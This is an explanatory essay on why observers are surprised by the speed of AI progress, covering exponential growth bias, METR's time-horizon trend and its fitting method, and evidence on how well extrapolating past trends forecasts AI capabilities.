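# Surprise at the speed of AI progress, and how well past progress predicts what comes next

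## What a "holy cow moment" is and what can cause one

A "holy cow moment" is the point at which an observer realises that AI systems are improving faster than they had expected. People often argue that if those who follow the field closely are repeatedly surprised, progress must be speeding up or the usual forecasts must be too cautious. Either may be true, but steady progress can also surprise people, so the argument depends on what the observer expected and why.

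A well-known case dates from the end of 2024. That November, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original, unpublished mathematics problems. The best AI systems solved about 2% of them, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought that the hardest ones would "resist AIs for several years at least". On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and reported a score of about 25%. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, wrote that the results were "far better than our team expected so soon after release". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, had expected such a score to take more than a year. *o3 oh my*, a web essay on the announcement, quotes a participant in the launch who had expected AI to take longer to reach o3's rating on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers.

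Two facts complicate this example. OpenAI had sponsored FrontierMath, and many of the contributors did not know it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the institute needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Also, about a quarter of the problems are at the level of a mathematics olympiad or an undergraduate course, while Tao's remark was about the hardest ones. So some onlookers were probably shocked because they misunderstood the test. That does not explain Sevilla's reaction, since his own institute had built it.

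"Holy cow moment" is an informal phrase with no agreed definition and several ruder variants. For Turing Post's *FOD#104*, a newsletter issue of June 2025, the editor asked people at an AI engineering conference in San Francisco for their "holy shit" moment of the year. One had woken up to find that an agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps by itself) had finished some coding work better than they could have. Another had watched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately solve a problem that a human had failed to solve. A third named meeting founders aged nineteen or twenty, which has little to do with the speed of AI progress. In other answers, reliable coding agents were among the things that were "not there yet". These anecdotes give some idea of what the experience is like, but not of how common it is, because they come from people who build AI products, chose to attend an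 AI conference, and agreed to answer a question that presupposed such a moment.

Surprise can count as evidence only if it is defined more narrowly, as seeing a result that one had given a low probability beforehand. By this definition, a person who had no expectation can be impressed but not surprised. Disappointment can also be a form of surprise, when something that looked nearly certain doesn't happen.

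Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, a contest essay written before August 2022 for a public forecasting site, gives examples of milestones arriving both earlier and later than predicted. When AlphaStar beat a professional player at the strategy game StarCraft in January 2019, the site's forecasters still expected the event to be six months away, down from eighteen months before the competition. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, no program had met the conditions two and a half years after one predicted date. The author reported being surprised in two of the nine fields examined, but admitted setting no threshold for surprise in advance. The author also conceded the main objection to the essay's argument, that a well-calibrated forecaster (one whose stated probabilities match how often things happen) should predict events too late about as often as too soon.

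Even a good forecaster will be surprised sometimes. Someone who gives a 5% chance to each of forty results should expect about two of them to happen. Fast surprises are also easier to notice than slow ones, because an unexpected success comes with a date, an announcement and a chart, while usually nothing marks the absence of an expected one. A collection of holy cow moments will therefore lean towards fast surprises, whether or not they were more common than slow ones.

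### The measures

Most claims about the speed of AI rest on a handful of measures.

A benchmark, such as FrontierMath, is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. It is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. If three rival models get 97%, 98% and 98%, researchers can't tell from the test which of them is better, or whether next year's model improves on all of them. They then write a harder test, on which scores start again near zero. Researchers created FrontierMath partly because earlier benchmarks were saturated. A new, hard test also makes current systems look weak just before the next ones arrive.

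The doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If a quantity starts at V and doubles every T months, then after t months it is V × 2^(t/T). With a doubling time of four months, the quantity doubles three times in a year and ends up eight times as large, compared with twice as large for a doubling time of twelve months.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. A quantity with a constant doubling time makes a straight line on this scale, but on an ordinary scale it makes a curve that looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Two people can see the same data in the two formats and form opposite impressions of whether anything unusual has happened lately.

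A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, because it succeeds more reliably on shorter tasks.

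Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Suppose one model gets 90% on an easy test and another gets 40% on a hard one. The raw percentages aren't comparable, but if enough other models have taken both tests, their results show how much harder the second is, and the index can place both models on one scale. ECI points are not percentages and have no maximum. A rise from 140 to 150 means a stronger model, but not a 7% stronger one.

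### Four causes

Suppose an observer follows a measure of AI ability that has doubled every period so far, from 1 to 2 to 4. The table shows four ways this observer, or a less attentive one, can be astonished.

| Cause | What the measure does | What the observer had in mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A jump | 1, 2, 4, 16, 32, 64 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| An acceleration | 1, 2, 4, 16, 64, 256 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
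| A poor forecast | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Not looking | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 1, the only reading they had seen |

A jump is a result well above what the earlier trend predicted for its date, after which growth resumes at the old rate from a higher level. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. Both series stand at 16 at the fourth reading, but by the last column the jump series has reached 64 and the acceleration series 256. At the time of the shock, an observer cannot tell from the measure alone which of the two has happened, and has to wait for further readings or find other evidence about the cause.

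François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize and devised its puzzle tests, called o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase" in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces. OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on the first of those tests. A step function stays flat and then rises abruptly. One such rise on one test could reflect a jump, the start of an acceleration, or smooth growth in some underlying ability that the test did not register until late.

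A poor forecast can cause a holy cow moment even when the technology is progressing at its usual rate. This is easy to confuse with acceleration, because in both cases progress exceeds expectations. The journalist behind Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* had predicted in mid-2024 that the next generation of language models would disappoint. After reasoning models arrived, he came to think that progress was continuing and "maybe even accelerating". He may well be right, but his failed prediction is not by itself evidence of acceleration, since an overly pessimistic forecast would have failed under a constant rate too.

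Someone who was not following AI had no real forecast, though most people implicitly expect things to be roughly as they last saw them. Such a person formed a picture of AI at some point, perhaps by trying a chatbot, and kept it. In 2024, even people who used AI every week could easily miss its progress, because the large gains came in difficult mathematics, science and programming. Performance on everyday requests, such as drafting emails, improved only a little.

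A single moment can also have several causes. Some of the shock at o3 may have come from a real jump in the results, and some from misjudging how hard the problems were. Surprise is evidence of faster progress only to the extent that poor forecasting and inattention don't explain it.

### How steady growth can shock

The poor forecast in the table adds one where it should double, a common human error that psychologists call exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a review of the research, follows the economists Stango and Zinman in defining it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively".

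The experiments go back to a 1975 study by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. They showed people a short series that grew exponentially and asked them to continue it by intuition. A typical series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for five successive years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and continuing at that rate for another five years gives 22,026. Ninety per cent of participants guessed less than half the correct value.

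Two years later Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, restated the finding as a formula. If a series multiplies by e^b at every step, people continue it as though it multiplied by α × e^(βb), where α is close to 1 and β is the share of the exponent that they take into account. For most people β was about 0.20 with tables of numbers and 0.04 with graphs. In the example above b equals 1, so a person with α = 1 and β = 0.20 multiplies by 1.22 at each step instead of 2.72, and reaches about 400 after five steps. With a graph, and β = 0.04, the same person reaches about 180. They see that the series grows and apply a consistent growth factor, but the factor is much too small.

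Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and objects that researchers keep citing it, increasingly often, without reading it critically. Later work with different designs is therefore better evidence for the bias.

One of the clearest of these is an experiment by Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*. On 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, they tested 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying mathematics, science or engineering. The students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and had to estimate, without a calculator, how many there would be in 30 days. Half read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other half read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate of growth. The right answer is about one million. Among students given the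 daily percentage, the median guess was 15,000 and 90% guessed too low. Among those given the doubling time, the median was 256,000 and 67% guessed too low. When growth was slower (9% a day, or a doubling every eight days, for a true total of about 13,000), the median was 5,000 with the daily percentage and 15,000 with the doubling time.

Growth is easier to grasp when it is given as doubling times, the form in which METR and others report AI trends, but at the faster rate the median guess in that format was still only a quarter of the true number. Being aware of the error didn't prevent it either, since 83% of the students in one group and 91% in the other thought that most other participants had guessed too low. Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases the country would avoid if it cut the fast growth rate to the slow one. Most students drastically underestimated that number too, by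 more than expected from their errors on the separate questions. People who misjudge growth seem to misjudge a change in growth even more, which suggests that the practical difference between, say, a seven-month and a four-month doubling time is hard to feel.

In one study in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants did no forecasting and instead stated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their average answers formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. So people can misremember even growth they have just lived through as more linear than it was. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found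 that they continued straight-line trends accurately but consistently underestimated noisy exponential ones. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), with 122 participants, guesses fell furthest short when the chart had an ordinary scale and the epidemic was already well advanced, and came near the target on a logarithmic scale.

In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski suggests that the error is so persistent because people are more familiar with linear relationships. Most quantities in daily life are linear. For example, a bath that runs twice as long uses twice as much water.

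Suppose someone sees the length of task that a model can handle go from one hour to two in four months. If they expect it to grow by an hour every four months, they will predict four hours after a year and seven hours after two. If it keeps doubling instead, the true figures are eight and 64. After a year the gap is a factor of two, which they might put down to luck with one model. After two years it is a factor of about nine, which comes as a shock even though the doubling time has not changed.

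But the experiments measured quick guesses, most of them by students. A professional forecaster can use a spreadsheet or a logarithmic chart instead of guessing, so the bias explains the general public's surprise better than Sevilla's. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, also told their participants to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited". A low answer is an error in arithmetic only under that assumption, and nobody can promise that AI progress will continue uninhibited. A person who expects less than the doubling implies may have misunderstood exponential growth, or may have understood it and doubted that it would last.

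### Rare looks, useful thresholds and unreleased models

Surprise also depends on how often a person checks. At a four-month doubling time, someone who looks once a month sees a rise of about 19% each time, which is easy to overlook. Someone who looks once a year sees an eightfold change, or a 64-fold change after two years away. The person who checks yearly may well report a leap on the same curve where the person who checks monthly saw nothing special.

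Checking on AI progress often may not protect people from surprise. In a 1978 experiment, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students in Leiden the same stretches of exponential growth as three, five or seven data points and asked them to continue the series. More points made the guesses worse. Students who saw three points gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, and so nearer the truth. Wagenaar and Timmers favour the explanation that people look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when the points lie closer together. If so, someone who reads every model announcement can be up to date about the present and still underestimate next year's progress. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the experiment tested twenty-second guesses in a classroom, and the students who saw fewer points were generally readier to name large numbers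 rather than better at grasping the growth.

Models also often become useful only when their skill passes a threshold, so their usefulness can jump even if their skill improves gradually. If a job has twenty steps that must all succeed, and the steps fail independently, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it finishes in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. The first and last models differ by only nine percentage points on a test of single steps, but the first is of little use to someone who wants the whole job done, while the last is nearly as useful as a colleague. The threshold also differs from job to job, which would explain why one engineer at the San Francisco conference was astonished by coding agents while another found that they still needed close supervision.

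The economist Tyler Cowen described such a progression in a January 2023 column that Jewish World Review carried. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did not wow him. GPT-3 intrigued him in 2020, and ChatGPT, released in late 2022, left him very impressed. He wrote that the models had gone from curiosities to an integral part of the work routines of many people he knew. They had become useful even though ChatGPT, the same column reports, got a D in a colleague's undergraduate economics exam.

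Finally, outsiders see only some of the AI systems that exist, because companies train and test models for some time before release and may keep the strongest version for themselves. OpenAI published o3's results before the public could use the model. In early 2025, commentators noticed that OpenAI had reported a FrontierMath score of 32% while Epoch AI had measured a lower one. The most likely explanation was that OpenAI had tested its best internal version and Epoch AI had tested the public one. If a company's internal systems are four months ahead of the public ones, and abilities double every four months, then even outsiders who follow every release will underestimate current abilities by half. A release then reveals several months of progress in one day, which looks like a jump to outsiders.

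### Past performance

Adverts for investment funds carry a warning that past performance does not guarantee future results, and simple arithmetic supports it. If a thousand fund managers chose shares by tossing a coin, and so had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 would beat it five years in a row. Those 31 would advertise records that look superb, but each would still have only an even chance of beating the market in the sixth year.

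Some records are a good guide to the future because whatever produced them carries over. For example, an official can estimate how many ten-year-olds a country will have next year by counting the nine-year-olds it has now. The estimate is rarely far off, because almost all of the same children will still be there.

People remember the AI benchmarks on which scores jumped and forget those on which little changed, much as adverts for investment funds feature the winners. But AI progress also rests on chips, money and research staff, which companies build up over years and which do not disappear suddenly. How well past progress predicts future progress depends on how far these causes persist, and at what strength. If they persist much as before, one can simply extend the trend. If AI systems begin to do a growing share of the work of improving AI, progress will be faster than the trend predicts,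 and if money, electricity or good ideas become scarce, it will be slower.

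## The case that steady trends predict AI progress well

Some forecasters rely on trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past results and extending it to predict future ones. They think most surprises about AI progress happen because people didn't extend a trend that was already visible.

In *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, a talk to software engineers, METR researcher Joel Becker (2025) called straight lines on logarithmic plots a "very highly underrated" forecasting tool that had worked well over many orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). By default, he expects such a line to continue for about as many orders of magnitude as it has already covered, unless something disrupts the inputs. This is a bold default when applied to METR's time horizons, which rose about three and a half orders of magnitude, from 2 seconds for GPT-2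 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Another three and a half would bring them to tasks that take a skilled person three years of full-time work. At one doubling every seven months, that would happen near the end of 2031.

Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the game-playing program AlphaGo at DeepMind and is now at Anthropic, published the essay "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" in September 2025, when many commentators were calling AI a bubble. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he compared them to the politicians and journalists who were slow to react to Covid-19 in early 2020, even though its scale was "obvious from extrapolating the exponential trends". He then presented results from several evaluations on which AI was still improving exponentially. Schrittwieser has a stake in this conclusion, since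 his employer sells AI models. Epidemics also stop growing exponentially at some point, so the comparison supports extending a curve for a while but doesn't show for how long.

### How METR fits its trend

People most often extend METR's trend line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases it on how long 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, take a person. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and used the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as the length of each task. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate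 the time themselves.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0, to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The fit gives the values of h and β. When t = h, the bracket is zero and p = σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

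Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. Its chance of success is 50% on a one-hour task, about 80% on a 12-minute task, and about 20% on a five-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical of real models.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues estimate at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. As a rough check, the horizon grew from 2 seconds to 110 minutes in a little over six years. That is a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings, at slightly more than six months each. The fitted line gives a longer doubling time because o3, the last point, lies above it.

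The method uses release dates only in its last step, so nothing in it forces the points onto a straight line. The exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) make this point in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis that criticises other parts of the method.

METR is more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon. If its tasks are unusually easy for AI, it overestimates every model's horizon, which raises the line without making it steeper. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the same abilities would arrive less than two years later than the line implies, because a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings.

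The slope has also stayed about the same through several changes in METR's method. Using 80% horizons instead of 50% ones gives a doubling time of 204 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, the same as with the old set. Beyond METR's own tasks, its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming doubled every two to six months. David Rein, who helped write the original paper, called the result an "extremely robust systematic trend" in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord, who doesn't work at METR, wrote in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the line is so strikingly clear that it probably measures something real.

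A doubling of the time horizon may not mean the same thing everywhere on the trend line. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty follows this pattern over most of the range but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but the line could be straight partly because of the units, and its slope in the years when models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range is weaker evidence about later years than it seems.

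### A projection over one year

Two recent Claude releases provide a test of this view. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR's January 2026 table lists its 50% horizon as 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. If the horizon doubles every T days, the projected horizon for Opus 4.6 is 2^(346/T) hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 346 days | Projected horizon | When METR published the rate |
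| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 207 days | 1.7 | 3.2 hours | March 2025, as "seven months" |
| 120 days | 2.9 | 7.4 hours | July 2025, after a hint in March |
| 89 days | 3.9 | 15 hours | January 2026 |

METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Projecting from a doubling every seven months, the headline result at the time, gave a horizon just over a quarter as long. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would have arrived in March 2027, thirteen months later than it did. With a doubling every 120 days, it would have arrived at the end of April 2026, less than three months late.

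How strongly this supports trend extrapolation depends on which rate we could have expected a forecaster to choose. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, recounts that METR's original report mentioned that the doubling time might have shortened to between three and five months in 2024. But only six models supported that estimate. In the current version of the paper, 2024's models alone give a doubling time of 143 days, and Kwa and colleagues say they have low confidence in the recent trend. By July 2025, METR was stating without hedging that the doubling time had been about four months since 2024, so a forecaster who read its work closely that summer could have come fairly close to the truth. The 89-day rate was also close to the outcome, but it doesn't count as a successful forecast, because METR published it one week before Opus 4.6 and fitted it partly to models released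 during the period in question.

The 60-minute and 12-hour figures also aren't quite comparable, because only the 12 hours includes a correction to METR's curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the mistake, which METR had recently corrected, lowering the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. But even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon fell by the full 20%, the projections would only drop to 2.5, 5.9 and 12 hours, and the seven-month rate would look slightly worse. The measured 12 hours is also imprecise, because METR has few tasks that long. One of the paper's main authors complains in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that people overstate the precision of the measurements.

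Defenders of extrapolation can fairly reply that the alternatives did worse. A horizon that doubles every seven months and stands at 60 minutes has grown by 30 minutes in the last seven months. The experiments on exponential growth found that people commonly make the error of expecting growth to continue by the same amount each period. Someone who made that error here would have predicted a horizon of less than two hours, and someone who expected no change would have predicted one hour. Even the slowest exponential projection was more accurate than both.

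The example also exposes a weakness, because "the trend" did not give a single forecast. Three rates that each looked defensible gave forecasts that differed by a factor of nearly five after less than a year. Anyone who predicts that progress will follow the trend therefore also needs to specify the years over which they measured it.

### The record of other technologies

AI has only a few years of comparable measurements, so older technologies provide better evidence on how far to trust steady trends. The familiar example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) reports that transistors became roughly a hundred million times cheaper over 38 years, at a fairly steady pace. Solar panels cost about 2,330 times less per watt in 2013 than in 1956. But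 the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive.

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong a forecaster would have been who simply extended each line. They model a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average change per year (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a lucky discovery makes something 10% cheaper than expected this year, next year's fall starts from the lower price. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value of y plus τ times the average yearly change over the last m years.

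Two things then go wrong. New shocks accumulate, and the average change over the past m years differs somewhat from the true drift. The expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the new shocks and the second from the misjudged drift. The second term grows with the square of the distance, because a wrong slope causes a larger error the further one extends the line, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The table gives the typical size of the error, which is the square root of this expression, in multiples of K.

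| Years ahead | Record of 5 years | Record of 16 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

A short record hardly matters for next year's forecast but matters a good deal after ten years.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by using it to forecast costs that were already known. They had data on 66 technologies, including memory chips, DNA sequencing, dozens of industrial chemicals and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. From each possible starting year, they used only the previous five changes in cost to forecast the cost in every later year of the series. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for at most twenty years ahead.

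The errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, meaning that an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. With an autocorrelation parameter of 0.63, the model fitted well at nearly all distances. However, they chose that value to match the errors, and a direct estimate from the cost data gave only 0.25.

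Their test supports the extrapolators. Some of the trends broke, but the breaks were "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". Forecasts improved as the record lengthened, up to the 16 years they could examine properly, as one would expect if each technology progressed at a fairly constant rate. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

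But Farmer and Lafond kept only the technologies that had improved over the whole period, which removed cases such as nuclear electricity, where a forecaster might have extended an early fall in cost that did not last. They also found that technologies that improve faster are harder to predict. Across their sample, K, the size of the shocks, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement (both on the scale of natural logarithms). A technology that improves by 0.5 a year therefore has shocks about seven times as large as one that improves by 0.05.

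AI's seven-month doubling time is a yearly improvement of 1.22 on that scale, faster than any of the 53, and the rule would make K about 0.95. With six years of data, a forecast would typically be off by a factor of nearly three in either direction after one year, and by a factor of more than seven after three. By that measure, the result for Opus 4.6, nearly four times the seven-month projection, was only a somewhat larger miss than usual. This is a rough guide to how surprised to be, because costs and time horizons are different quantities and METR's time horizons may be steadier than the rule implies.

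Forecasts based on METR's trend line seem too confident. Kwa and colleagues extended the line to a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) and estimated that AI would reach it in mid-2029, with an 80% interval only about two years wide. They warn that this interval doesn't account for future changes in the trend, and that real forecasts will have larger errors. Their method fits a line through all the points, which treats each AI model's deviation from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond compared this kind of statistical model with a random walk. They preferred the random walk because shocks to a technology persist and because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

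The best rule for the 53 technologies was to use the longest record available. But for METR's data, that means using the seven-month doubling time, which gave the worst of the three projections. Farmer and Lafond noted that a shorter record can be better if the underlying rate is changing. Whether the rate has changed for AI would have to be tested separately.

### Why a trend should last

*AI ‘time horizons’ are mostly not about time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that METR's trend line "exposes no deeper mechanism" and so gives little reason for confidence in its predictions. A trend's good record does not explain why the trend held, so people who extrapolate from it need to name causes that carry over from one year to the next.

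Their usual answer is that the inputs to AI have themselves been growing steadily. The main one is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model and running experiments. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide the pieces of a more exact version. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but in different units. GPT-4 has 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. Among models built with the same recipe, capability C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

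C = k × log F + b

Here b is the quality of the algorithms. If compute (F) grows by the same factor every year, log F grows by the same amount every year, and C rises in a straight line as long as b does too. Ho and colleagues also found that C predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), so a steady rise in C goes with a horizon that doubles at regular intervals. If C rises by 0.55 units a year, the rate they measured for frontier models, the horizon doubles about every four months.

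Exponential growth in spending can produce exponential growth in horizons without anything unusual happening. Each equal step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, and companies have kept paying for it. Better algorithms also account for much of the progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even if compute stayed constant, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. They had usable data on only three families of models, all from Meta's LLaMA series, so although this explanation is credible, it is unclear how much of the progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms.

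Becker concludes that if compute and time horizons are causally proportional, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of horizons, so a seven-month doubling time would become fourteen months. He derives the proportionality from an economic assumption he calls standard but very contestable, and he expects it to hold only until AI can rapidly improve its own software without extra hardware. He also thinks growth in compute may slow, most likely because even the largest companies have limited budgets.

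This answer moves the question from AI's abilities to the supply of chips, electricity and money, which could run short. That is still useful because outsiders can see investment plans and half-built data centres before the models trained in them exist, so forecasters have some warning of when to stop trusting the line. The weak point is b, because nobody can count next year's algorithmic ideas in advance, and a single important one can raise the line even when compute grows as before.

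### A backtest on AI

To test extrapolation, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capability scores of frontier models up to the start of September 2024, then extended it and compared it with the scores of the following year's models. The line slightly underestimated those scores.

The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models such as o1 and o3. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose that date as "in some sense maximally pessimistic", because it came immediately before a change of method that the data from earlier models could not reflect. The forecast still missed only slightly, which supports straight-line extrapolation and may surprise people who remember the shock of o3's results in late 2024.

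One forecast from one starting date is much weaker evidence than the thousands that Farmer and Lafond could score. It also looked only one year ahead, where their formula gives the smallest expected errors. Ho and colleagues have since extended the line three years, to October 2028, where it gives a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They caution that the forecast doesn't account for what drives the trend. Compute could grow more slowly, or AI could begin to speed up its own development. The backtest forecast was too low, as was METR's seven-month line, but the two errors are hardly independent because they cover overlapping periods and many of the same models.

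## The case that past trends make forecasts too slow

METR's seven-month trend and the AI backtest were both too slow, and some forecasters think this was not a coincidence. They argue that a trend leaves out the tasks AI cannot do yet, the training methods nobody has invented, and the growing help that AI gives its developers.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolating only from what AI can already do leaves out most of what matters. A forecaster can only fit a curve to scores that change, and on many tasks AI systems still score zero or close to it. According to Erdil, most of the economic gains still to come from AI lie in those tasks. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some competence.

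One forecast Erdil criticizes is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models can affect tasks that account for 20% of American wages, and automation is profitable for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Automation cuts labour costs on these tasks by 30%, and labour is half of their total cost, so the total cost falls by 15% and productivity rises by 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil finds this reasonable for a better version of current language models. But the 20% is based on what models could do at one moment. If they learned to do half of all tasks and nothing else changed, the same calculation would give about 2%.

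Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering, the abilities people cared about most by 2025.

Most of these examples are weaker evidence against trend lines than they seem, because the people involved assumed that AI would remain the same kind of technology rather than fitting a curve to a broad measure of ability. The exception is the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2012 asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability over the previous twenty years. He extrapolated from their answers that the rest would take a century or longer, though those answers were impressions rather than test scores.

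Time horizons also avoid part of the problem. A model that fails every eight-hour task still has a horizon, perhaps one hour, and the trend in horizons across models suggests when they will start to succeed at eight-hour tasks. Extrapolation also doesn't always produce cautious forecasts. In an Epoch AI podcast, Sevilla and Edelman extended current trends to forecast training runs a thousand times larger by 2030, AI that writes most code, and economic growth of 10% a year by 2035.

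Erdil's argument still holds for work that no good test covers. When he wrote, he knew of no high-quality benchmarks for robotics or remote office work, and a time horizon in software is little help in predicting when a robot will be able to clean a kitchen. Extending a straight line through scores near zero could put success decades or even centuries away, which he considers clearly unreasonable given how benchmark scores have changed in the past.

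For such tasks he recommends starting from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do them. By his estimates, the following would be enough to match it:

- about 10^15 calculations per second to run the system;
- about 10^24 calculations to train it, since a person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30;
- as much training data as a person takes in while growing up;
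- a learning algorithm smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit based on the size of the human genome, that takes far fewer than 10^45 calculations to discover, a limit based on how much useful computation evolution could have done.

Erdil thinks that for most tasks, developers already have everything on the list except the algorithm. They have used between 10^26 and 10^30 calculations so far, and he expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. He assumes that the number needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the present total and 10^45. That range spans 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, and a thousandfold increase covers three of them, so the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is 16% to 20%. He halves this to about 10% to allow for errors in the model, but argues that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher because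 developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The result depends heavily on assuming that all orders of magnitude are equally likely, and there is little evidence for this. The method also relies on a trend, because the thousandfold increase is an extrapolation.

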